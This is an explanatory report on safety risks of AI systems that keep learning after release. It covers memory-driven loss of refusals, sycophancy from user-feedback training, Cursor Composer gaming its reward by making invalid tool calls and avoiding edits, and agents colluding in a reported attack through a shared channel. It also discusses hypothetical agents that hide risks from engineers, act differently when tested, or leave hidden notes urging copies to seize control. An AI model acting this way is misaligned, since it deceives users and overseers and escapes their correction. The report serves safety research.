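| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 figures rose, which is strong evidence of a real effect even though some individual changes are small. For example, BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so Claude's increase there is six tasks.

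Longer prompts alone can make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memories with equally long but uninformative additions to the instructions. In this part of the study, where the agents updated their memories as they worked, GPT-4o's unsafe rate on BrowserART was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the uninformative additions. The other models they checked had similar results on BrowserART, so the content of the memories mattered much more than their length.

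The memories mostly contained advice on how to complete tasks. In one household test, an agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved advice about finding objects, activating them and breaking a task into steps, and then planned exactly how to carry out the instruction. Each piece of advice was harmless, but none covered when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once also made the agents less safe.

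Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. Annotators examined cases where memories turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In some, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its plan correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up 39% of Claude's cases in the household tests, but a much smaller share in most of the web tests. The practical danger is the same, but more training in refusing wouldn't address the cause in the same way.

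When agents updated their memories during use, unsafe behaviour generally rose early and then levelled off above its starting point. In the longest run, which covered over 800 steps with one model, Qwen3-32B, the unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or only about 20 more of the 657 test cases. This doesn't suggest a runaway decline in safety, but the run was short, since an agent handling 100 tasks a day would pass 800 in just over a week.

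### When agents also remember refusals

An agent in public use would also receive some harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added memories of 50 harmful tasks to the memories of harmless ones and tested four models. They controlled whether the added memories showed the agent carrying out harmful tasks, refusing them, or a mixture of both.

Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agents less safe as they continued to learn. Memories of refusals largely prevented this decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that they had started refusing too much. In the household tests, agents with a mixture of both kinds of memory fell between the two, with more unsafe behaviour than agents with only refusals but better performance on harmless tasks.

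Llama3 8B changed in the opposite way under test-time training, refusing both harmful and harmless requests less often. In both cases, learning seems to have changed how readily the system acts more than how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer therefore needs to test a learning system on both kinds of request, because a drop in harmful answers might only mean that the system has become less useful.

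### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Besides causing a model to lose refusals, further training can cause misbehaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported this effect in language models fine-tuned on insecure code and called it emergent misalignment. It is more worrying than ordinary forgetting because a developer who tested only the model's programming would miss the wider change.

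Shao and colleagues distinguish this from misevolution because Betley and colleagues deliberately selected insecure examples, while their own agents changed through ordinary activity. That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because agents in Shao and colleagues' tool experiments often wrote insecure code without being asked. If a developer trained an agent on its own past work, some of the data could resemble the insecure code in the fine-tuning experiment. Shao and colleagues did not train an agent on its insecure tools, so whether doing so would cause broad misbehaviour is unknown.

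The researchers suggest several explanations for the declines in their own experiments. Safety training may be shallow, since developers usually add it after a model has learned most of its abilities. They also suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience and that repeated feedback makes them focus more on completing the task. They didn't design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

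### Stronger models and attempted repairs

The newest models in the three main studies date from 2025, and many are older or much smaller than current commercial systems. Newer safety training could make models more resistant, but size and strong initial refusals are not reliable protection. The two largest models mostly withstood test-time training on the prompt. However, the 480-billion-weight programming agent refused almost everything at first, and its refusal rate still fell by 45 points after it gained a memory.

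Shao and colleagues also tried simple repairs. They gave the self-trained 7B base model additional safety training, told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, and added a safety instruction to the workflow step that chose between answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
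| Memory | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The additional training recovered most of the small loss in the first case, while the instructions recovered only about a quarter of the much larger losses in the other two. A different instruction worked far better for outside tools. Telling Qwen3-235B to check whether a project was safe before using it raised its refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%.

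## Feedback loops and the limits of forecasting

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the tasks. When a product learns from its users, however, its own answers affect what it learns from next. A user who gets a refusal may complain, rephrase the request or leave, and each reaction gives the model different data. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe agents that choose their own next input, for example by deciding which tool to call. In both cases the system helps create its own training data, which makes its behaviour harder to predict than if the data came from an unchanging source.

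### A refusal threshold that drifts

Here is an invented example. An assistant rates the risk of every request from 0 to 1 and refuses if the rating is above a threshold of 0.30. After release, it adjusts the threshold using reports from the public. Each complaint about an unnecessary refusal raises it by 0.001, and each report of harm lowers it by 0.01. A typical day brings 100 complaints and 2 harm reports:

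daily change = 100 × 0.001 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08

After five days the threshold is 0.30 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.70. The assistant now helps with a request it rates at 0.65, which it would have refused at release.

The threshold rises because people report over-refusal more often than harm. Someone who gets a refusal notices immediately and has a reason to complain. Someone who wanted dangerous help and received it has no reason to report it, and the victim may never find out that an assistant was involved. If the assistant caused 20 harms a day and people reported all of them, the threshold would fall by 0.10 a day. Counting each harm report ten times as heavily as a complaint isn't enough to make up for the missing reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical CodeBot that loses its refusals in much the same way.

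In practice, the number of reports would change with the threshold. Suppose complaints fall steadily to zero as the threshold approaches 1, while harm reports grow in proportion to it. The threshold then rises more slowly and settles at about 0.68, where the two kinds of report balance. If people reported twice as many of the harms, it would settle at about 0.52. A developer who sees the threshold level off can't conclude that it has reached a safe value, because the final value depends on how often people report problems.

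### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback contributed to a failure at OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

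OpenAI trained and tested a new version of GPT-4o before releasing it on 24 and 25 April, as it had done with five major updates since May 2024. The model was not learning live, but users' feedback still influenced it because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to training as an extra reward signal. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

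Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Those users seemed to like it, but such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one shared a weakness with the training. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

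By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A model's own writing can also create a feedback loop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to rewards for a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used answers written by the model as fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This habit was harmless, and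 unusual words are easy to search for. A slight tendency to agree with users could spread the same way and would be much harder to find.

### Cursor's training on live feedback

Cursor, the company behind the Composer model, comes closer to live learning. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

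Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The feedback loop is part of the design, because Cursor has to release each version to collect the data it needs to train the next one. When the model withholds a suggestion, Cursor doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted it.

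The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they did a similar amount of work. They benefited mostly from seeing fewer unwanted ones.

Composer showed smaller gains in quality. In A/B tests, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

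They also describe two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid request earns nothing. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting these requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward before the model stopped making most of its edits.

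Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating easier to catch, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. That is plausible for programming, where a broken tool request leaves the work undone, but less convincing for flattery, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. Cursor could also report only the cheating it noticed.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a much older but poorly documented example. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), users reportedly produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe.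 Tay is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model updates its weights, though people often describe it as a model that its users taught to be racist.

### Testing how a system changes

All these companies found their problems after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to look for such changes beforehand, by studying how a system develops as it learns.

A behavioural profile summarizes a learning system's full internal state, which is too large to follow directly. It covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how readily it refuses. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of their entire past. The profile leaves out individual facts the system has stored and the tools it can use, and no profile predicts behaviour perfectly. The system's behavioural trajectory is the path of its profile over time.

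Evaluators would first run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled test environment. The inputs could come from a script, simulated users who react to the answers, or the system's own choices. At regular intervals, evaluators would pause learning, run ordinary capability and safety tests, and then resume learning. In the invented example, daily tests would measure thresholds of 0.30, 0.38, 0.46 and so on.

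A monitor, a separate model trained on these results, would then predict a system's later profile from its current state and likely inputs. On day two, a good monitor could warn that the refusal threshold will probably pass 0.60 by day four. It should also report how uncertain the forecast is and raise an alarm if the system becomes less predictable or the inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an example from in-context learning, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how an LLM's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its prompt.

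The sandbox predicts real use only as well as its simulated users match real ones. If the simulated users reported all 20 daily harms, evaluators would see the threshold fall in the sandbox, but it would rise in real use. Like CodeBot, the system might also behave differently in a test.

### Sensitivity to small differences

Forecasts can fail even when the simulated users are realistic. A monitor relies on similar systems with similar experiences continuing to behave alike, but in a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

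Suppose a number x between 0 and 1 describes some aspect of a system's behaviour, and each round of learning changes it by the rule

new x = 4x(1 − x)

Two copies start with almost the same value:

| Rounds of learning | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The rule contains no randomness, and x never leaves the range from 0 to 1. So a bounded state, like an LTC's, doesn't make a system predictable. Under this rule, a small gap doubles on average in each round, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely gives only about ten more rounds of useful forecasts. Weather forecasters have the same problem, even though they understand the equations well.

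Some learning systems behave differently. In the version of the refusal example where the number of reports responds to the threshold, the gap between two copies shrinks by about 21% a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such update rules contractive and recommend that developers look for them. A contractive rule makes the outcome predictable, but in that example the outcome is still a threshold of 0.68.

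Some useful forecasts are possible even when a system is chaotic. Climate scientists can estimate how many hot days a decade will have without knowing which days they will be. Similarly, a developer with a million separate assistants might be able to predict that 2% will become unsafe, though not which ones. That would help the developer decide whether to release the product, but it wouldn't protect the users of the 20,000 assistants that became unsafe.

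### More than one end state

A learning system may also settle into one of several different patterns of behaviour, called attractors. In another invented example, cautious users leave an assistant when it becomes permissive, and the remaining users push it to become more so. When it becomes strict, the opposite happens. Each day its refusal threshold moves 10% further from 0.50, until it reaches 0 or 1. After six weeks, a copy that started at 0.49 refuses anything with the slightest risk, while one that started at 0.51 refuses nothing.

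If evaluators started every test at 0.30, each run would end at 0 within ten days, and they would conclude that the assistant might become useless but not dangerous. After release, a burst of complaints could push one copy above 0.50, and it would then drift to the opposite extreme.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on where it starts. Watching it settle into one pattern reveals nothing about the others. They think AI systems could have several end states for different reasons. A long conversation could lock a model into one way of behaving, stored notes could influence what the system retrieves and writes next, and weight updates could lead to different low points of the loss. Randomness might move a system out of a weak attractor, but users could strengthen the attractor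 by rewarding the behaviour that goes with it.

Chaos and extra end states can occur independently. Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with one pair of runs that diverges exponentially, or an extra end state with one run that reaches it. Proving that neither exists is much harder, because they would have to rule out both for every possible history. An attacker could search for the rare inputs that trigger either problem, and the resulting behaviour might continue long after the attack ended.

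### Objections to forecasting

The most fundamental objection is that general-purpose learning systems can't avoid these problems, in which case the monitors would fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and reply that only experiments can settle it. This is reasonable, but their position paper doesn't test the proposal, so the case for the monitors is unproven.

Filters on a model's outputs may not be enough. They can catch clearly harmful answers but may miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. The GPT-4o update supports this, because a single flattering answer may look harmless even though a model that flatters everyone has a serious fault.

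Another objection is that developers already use red-teaming and trial fine-tuning to explore what a model could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say that current methods leave out information about how each copy is used. They also reject testing after every update, the usual approach in online learning, because it suits a system with a few defined tasks better than an assistant that learns separately for each user.

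Pacchiardi and colleagues give their weakest reply to an objection about agents that users build from a released model. Critics say that thorough testing before release is already impossible, because users can combine a model with tools and memory in new ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that these agents also learn from context and so need the same kind of evaluation. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a developer could simulate agents that nobody has built yet.

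### Measuring how serious the obstacles are

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical runs of ordinary training. Changes made early reliably led to different networks, but this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on. That is mildly reassuring for a released model, which is long past the early phase. But the researchers measured differences in weights, internal activity and loss, and two networks with different weights may still be equally safe. A product that learns from its users also influences the data it later learns from, which could add instability that was absent from these runs.

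The experiments on agents don't settle the question either. The customer-service agent that became much less safe at round 60 might have crossed into a different end state, but one simulated history can't show whether a slightly different history would have prevented that.

Evaluators could test sensitivity directly by giving two copies of a model the same long series of inputs, except for one word, and pausing both at regular intervals to compare their behaviour. If the difference grew exponentially in many such pairs, forecasts would soon become unreliable. Evaluators would also need to run pairs with identical inputs. If those pairs diverged just as quickly, the randomness in an LLM's word choices would be enough to make long-range forecasts unreliable.

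Small differences between model versions are difficult to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a misalignment rate that appears to rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 questions per version, that is 4 bad answers versus 9, which could easily be chance. An evaluator would need about 4,000 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The paper found that most of the noise comes from the model's own variability, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better AI judge.

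Evaluators could look for multiple end states by starting many runs from different states, with different simulated users, and continuing each run until behaviour levels off. Separate clusters of final profiles would be strong evidence of more than one end state. If 1% of ordinary histories led to a dangerous end state, 100 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 runs a 5% chance. These figures don't apply to an attacker who looks for such histories.

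The most useful evidence would come from comparing forecasts with what deployed systems do. If a well-calibrated monitor gives each of 100 copies a 10% chance of becoming unsafe within a month, about ten should become unsafe. Accurate forecasts in the sandbox but poor ones on real copies would suggest that at least one obstacle is severe, or that the simulated users were unrealistic. Cursor could start with a simpler version of this test, since a release every five hours produces up to about 1,750 checkpoints a year. If Cursor has kept them, it could train a monitor on the first six months of checkpoints and test how well the monitor predicts the rest.

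## Whether a system's goals could change after release

A monitor might correctly predict that a system will refuse fewer requests next month but not identify the cause. The cause could be a new skill, a new habit or a change in the system's goals, and each calls for a different response.

### Skill, habit and goal

Suppose a company's programming agent always asks an engineer before it modifies the live database. The agent learns from its work, and six months later it has stopped asking. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the engineers like having fewer interruptions. At least three changes in the agent could explain this, and all of them would produce the same behavior until the agent's circumstances are different.

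| What changed | Why the agent stopped asking | If a change can't be reversed | If an engineer orders it to ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | It can tell which changes are easy to reverse, and recently all of them were | Asks | Asks |
| Habit | Engineers nearly always said yes, so learning weakened the step | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Goal | It puts finishing the task ahead of the engineers' control, and they might say no | Doesn't ask | Asks, but plays down the risk to get a yes |

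In this sense, a system has a goal if it tries other ways to reach the same outcome when one is blocked. A new instruction corrects the habit, but an agent with a changed goal finds a way around the instruction. It might also ask plainly whenever it recognizes a test, so even the last column wouldn't always reveal the changed goal.

Richard Ngo, a writer on AI alignment, distinguishes values, goals and strategies in *Value systematization*. Values are what an agent treats as desirable in itself, goals are outcomes that realize those values, and strategies are methods the agent drops when they stop being useful. He admits that the boundaries are fuzzy and that applying these terms to today's AI systems may be controversial. A weaker habit of refusing, without any change of goals, would be enough to explain the losses of refusal that researchers have measured so far.

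### Training that the developer didn't choose

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, propose three routes by which learning after release could change an agent's goals. They set out the details in one of the posts, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

The first route is through what the agent learns from its users' work. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and mix in examples of good behaviour. An agent that learns on the job would get much of its later training from whatever work its users give it, which nobody selects with safety in mind. This is in effect another phase of training, with a new objective of doing well at the job. If some jobs reward dishonesty or manipulation, and the agent applies what it learns there more widely, its goals could change. How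 far they could change depends on whether anything limits how much the updated agent can differ from the tested checkpoint.

The support for this comes mainly from analogies with people. Subramani and colleagues suggest that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulating others. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The experiment shows how easily a training task can reward concealment, but it is not evidence that the agent became deceptive in other work.

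Pushy people may choose sales jobs in the first place, which weakens the analogy. Even when a job does change someone, it may only change how they act at work. A negotiator who bluffs all day can be honest with friends, and an agent might learn to bluff only in negotiations. Narrow training can also narrow what a system values. In one of Ngo's hypothetical examples, an AI that values acquiring resources is trained only in settings where money is the sole resource, and may end up valuing just money.

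The objection is not decisive, because the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code shows that what a model learns from one task sometimes affects its behavior on others. The result gives some experimental support to the most doubtful step in this route, but no experiment has followed an agent through months of ordinary work to see whether its goals changed.

### Reflection that reorganizes values

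The second route, value systematization, doesn't require bad incentives. Ngo defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physics, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. In ethics, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

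For example, a medical assistant might start with three values: tell patients the truth, break bad news gently, and don't frighten people without reason. It could replace all three with "minimize distress". The assistant would still behave the same way in most conversations, since lies that come out later cause distress too. But if a patient will never discover the truth, the new value favours hiding a diagnosis, which the old value of telling the truth forbade. Tests based on ordinary conversations might never reveal the change.

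In this process, a pressure towards simplicity favours one broad value over many narrow ones, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping existing values and goals. The result can be good or bad. An AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might end up valuing benevolence towards other agents, while one that values curiosity and access to more tools might end up with the goal of gaining power over the world.

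Subramani and colleagues expect learning agents to reflect on their goals because planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. They list several things that could extend this questioning to an agent's highest goals:

- Its values conflict, as when being helpful and being harmless require different actions.
- Its developer encourages reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing the character it wants the model to have, hopes that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought.
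- It meets a situation where human preferences are unclear, so it has to work out what people would want.
- Its picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's.

A learning agent could also store its conclusions and reason from them next time, so a single session of reflection could have lasting effects.

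There are good reasons to doubt that this would have much effect. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the series, presents two serious counterarguments: agents may reflect only on their strategies, or their training may give them good enough values that reflection changes little. In theory, an agent that judges a proposed new goal by its present goals would also normally reject it, because adopting it would make the present goals less likely to be achieved. However, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes the formal results on goal preservation as conditional and about idealized agents. A language model with conflicting values also has no single standard for judging the change.

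Expert opinion is also uncertain. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey for the same series, eight of nine respondents expected learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents capable of transforming the economy.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

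The closest experiment to the second route is Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Six models from four companies each started with an empty system prompt. In every round, a model drafted a new prompt for itself, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model was told to improve itself, in others it was told to make itself happier, and in others it was given no goal. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and one continued to the 101st version of the prompt.

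The values in the prompts were stable, although the words expressing them changed. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models and persisted even through the longest run. A search of the 134 prompts that models wrote without an assigned goal found no words about domination, deception or power-seeking.

The instruction to become happier had a larger effect. In eight of those 18 runs, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user. GPT-4o's prompts stopped describing it as an AI, and in one run Grok-4 renamed itself Lumen. The models may simply have been following an instruction to focus on themselves, but their self-descriptions changed more easily than their stated values.

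This is mildly reassuring about reflection, but it leaves two large gaps. Stroganov measured what was in the prompts, not whether the models acted on it, and a model can mislead people even when its prompt praises honesty. The weights also stayed fixed, so every version came from the same underlying model and may have kept reverting to the values from its original training. An agent that trained on its own conclusions would change its weights and lose that stabilizing influence.

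### Spread through shared memory

The third route begins with a goal that is rare. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that shared memory could make such a goal common. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and "memetic" means spreading from mind to mind, as ideas do. The argument has four steps:

1. Copies of a model share a long-term memory, or updates to their weights, because this makes them more useful.
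2. Occasionally, one copy develops a long-term goal that involves influencing the future.
3. Such a goal gives the copy a reason to pass it on, which most other dispositions don't.
4. So these goals spread more readily than others, and many of them are dangerous.

In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It leaves a note in a memory bank that humans can't read, encouraging later copies to do something about it. As notes accumulate, an occasional complaint could become a lasting motive to take control from the developer.

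Whether such a goal spreads depends on how quickly copies of the system pick it up and lose it, as with an infection. Suppose one of 10,000 copies has the goal, and the number with it grows by half each day. After 15 days, about 440 copies would have it. If deletions and ignored notes instead made the number shrink by a tenth each day, the goal would soon disappear. Nobody has measured this rate for goals in a real system.

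Early parallels include the "spiral personas" that Subramani and colleagues mention, which are characters that chatbots adopt in some conversations. Chatbots in these personas persuade users to post text online that evokes the same character in other chats. A shared memory would be a more direct channel, because people would not have to carry the text from one model to another. Programming agents working on the same task already share a file of instructions.

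Mallen called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has since investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. This is strong evidence that a harmful project can spread between agents through a shared channel, but it doesn't show that lasting values spread from task to task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate how influence travels, rather than as a case of agents changing themselves.

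A reader commenting on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes the best case against this route. Selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if intense training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, text memories are unlikely to. The reader concedes that this argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to prevent such goals in training but did nothing after release, because a tendency suppressed in training could then return.

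The three routes could also reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad goal in one kind of work, extend it to other situations through reflection, and then pass it to other copies of itself.

### The alignment drift hypothesis

A more general worry, also discussed on Redwood Research's blog, is the alignment drift hypothesis, which holds that repeated modification makes a system less aligned even if every change passes a check for looking aligned. The reasoning is that each modification has side effects, and no check detects all of them. Because there are far more ways to be misaligned than aligned, the undetected ones would do more harm than good, and they would accumulate.

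If only a small fraction of possible value systems are good, random changes to a good one will usually make it worse. This resembles the increase of entropy, or disorder, in physics. Shuffling a sorted pack of cards disorders it because almost all of its possible orders are unsorted.

But the second law of thermodynamics only rules out a decrease in entropy in an isolated system. A refrigerator uses energy to keep its contents cold, and a person can keep re-sorting the cards. Most mutations that affect a vital gene are harmful, but natural selection has similarly preserved such genes for hundreds of millions of years, because organisms with broken copies leave fewer descendants. Learning also differs from shuffling, because the data set the direction of a model's updates, and that direction could be better or worse than random. The comparison is a good reason to think that alignment needs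 maintenance, but it doesn't show that maintenance must fail.

Selection can prevent drift only if it acts against the changes that matter. Fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes over many generations, partly because poor sight is no longer a disadvantage. Similarly, if developers test whether an agent is polite but never whether it is honest when nobody can check, their tests don't protect its honesty from drift.

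The check also needs a fixed standard, such as the released version. Suppose a test detects a change of 1 or more on some scale, and each update moves the system 0.1 in the same direction. If the test compares each version only with the previous one, every update passes, even though the system has moved by 10 after 100 updates. A comparison with the released version would detect the change at the tenth update.

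Finally, corrections have to keep pace with damage. If D is the accumulated drift, b the amount each update adds, and c the fraction that corrections remove each time, then

new D = (1 − c)D + b

When c is above 0, drift settles at b/c. If b = 0.1 and c = 0.1, meaning corrections remove a tenth of the drift each time, drift settles at 1. With the same b, it settles at 10 if c = 0.01 and grows without limit if c = 0. The real values of b and c are unknown, and c is 0 for any change the check can't detect.

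A system that chooses its own updates may fail all these conditions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that when a revised system selects its own successors, guarantees about the old selection process need rechecking. In Stroganov's experiment, GPT-4o kept adopting new prompts as improvements, but in 20 blind comparisons of answers written with successive prompts, the judge couldn't reliably tell them apart. For GPT-5.1, the judge preferred the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer one's three times, with no clear difference in seven cases. That gap could be chance, and the comparisons were of answer quality, so they are evidence of weak selection, not of drifting values.

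*SAHOO* (2026) uses "alignment drift" more narrowly, to mean measurable shifts in the meaning, vocabulary, structure or statistics of a model's responses, and proposes safeguards that detect them. Such measurements could catch many problems early, but they could miss the changes the hypothesis is about, which are harmful but still look fine. Chen and colleagues treat drift through repeated selection for usefulness as a possible mechanism, which is about as much as the evidence supports, and they do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

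### Why goals might hold or improve

A developer may be able to make a model's values hard to change through character training, which teaches the model a consistent set of values and ways of behaving. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that better versions of this training will make the assistant's character difficult to override, even after substantial further training. But experiments have already shown that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, though a model could lose some refusals and still keep most of its values.

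Keeping what an agent learns in readable text would also help, because a person or another AI system could look for signs of a changed goal before the agent acted on it. The notes would show what the agent had retained as well as what it had seen. However, harmless-looking advice has already made agents less safe, and Mallen warns that a model could hide messages in ordinary wording. One survey respondent doubted that people could read so much text. Text files are also easy to copy, so an agent whose learned personality consisted entirely of text could reproduce that personality without access to the model's weights.

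Learning could also improve a system's goals. A frozen model with a mistaken value keeps it until the next version. If a learning agent handled a new situation badly, its developer could correct it soon afterwards. Subramani and colleagues think this could work better than adding another line to the system prompt, but they note that methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them more fully, provided it was honest.

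Deeper understanding could improve values that were sound but too narrow. Someone who at first cares only about the people nearby may come to care about strangers and animals, and Ngo counts this as systematization too. One survey respondent hoped that continued learning would give AI systems a better sense of human values, or lock in good ones. These two hopes conflict, because whatever protects good values from change would also protect mistaken ones.

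Ngo also describes how further training could remove a bad goal. If an AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal that rarely affects what it does, training may discard the goal and keep the good behaviour, because behaving well without the goal is simpler. No experiment in these sources tests this, so it is as speculative as the proposed ways goals might get worse.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes experiments that could replace some of these arguments with evidence. In one, researchers would train a model to pursue one goal in some situations and a conflicting goal in others, then put it in a situation that activates both. They would let it reflect, train it on its conclusions, and see which goal it pursued afterwards. In another, they would teach a model that explorers had found a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, then test whether it began to value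 that animal's life as it values the lives of other animals.

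## Overseeing and regulating a model that keeps learning

Developers can stop a harmful update without knowing whether it changed a skill, a habit or a goal. They can filter what the model learns from, restrict which weights may change, or test the updated model before anyone uses it. If a harmful update still gets through, logs and saved checkpoints help them find and undo it. All of these controls have gaps, and some laws that apply to learning systems depend on these controls.

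### Filtering what the model learns

A filter is a classifier that checks each example before the model trains on it. It catches openly harmful material, such as working malware or racist messages that users try to teach a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 out of a million examples are harmful, and the filter classifies harmful and harmless examples correctly 99% of the time. It removes 990 harmful examples and lets 10 through. It also discards 9,990 harmless ones, about ten for every harmful example it catches.

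Losing 1% of the good data matters mainly because the errors won't be random. The filter will mostly discard legitimate work that looks dangerous, such as security research, so the model will learn least from the users who do that work.

A filter also can't stop harmless data from doing damage. Training on school mathematics has weakened models' refusals, and agents have become less safe after storing advice from harmless tasks. A filter can't supply missing data either. In the example of the drifting refusal threshold, every complaint was genuine, and the problem was that nobody reported the harm.

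### Restricting which weights can change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests building models with stable parts that hold their safe behaviour and plastic parts that learn from use, though it acknowledges that current models have no such division. Adapters and sparse memory layers keep the original weights fixed, but the model's answers still depend on both the fixed and the changing parts.

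The fragile network Q from the discussion of tests before release illustrates the difficulty. Q refused a harmful request only because its second layer cancelled out two large values from its first, and one harmless update disrupted that cancellation. Freezing the first layer would not have helped, because the change in the second layer was enough to make Q comply. Freezing the second layer instead would have preserved the refusal and still let Q's output for the ordinary question improve from 1 to 1.2. It is easy to work out which layer to freeze in a two-layer network, but nobody can reliably do this for a large language model.

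Freezing weights usually reduces the compute needed for training, but it limits what the model can learn. It also doesn't detect problems, so the developer still has to test the trained model.

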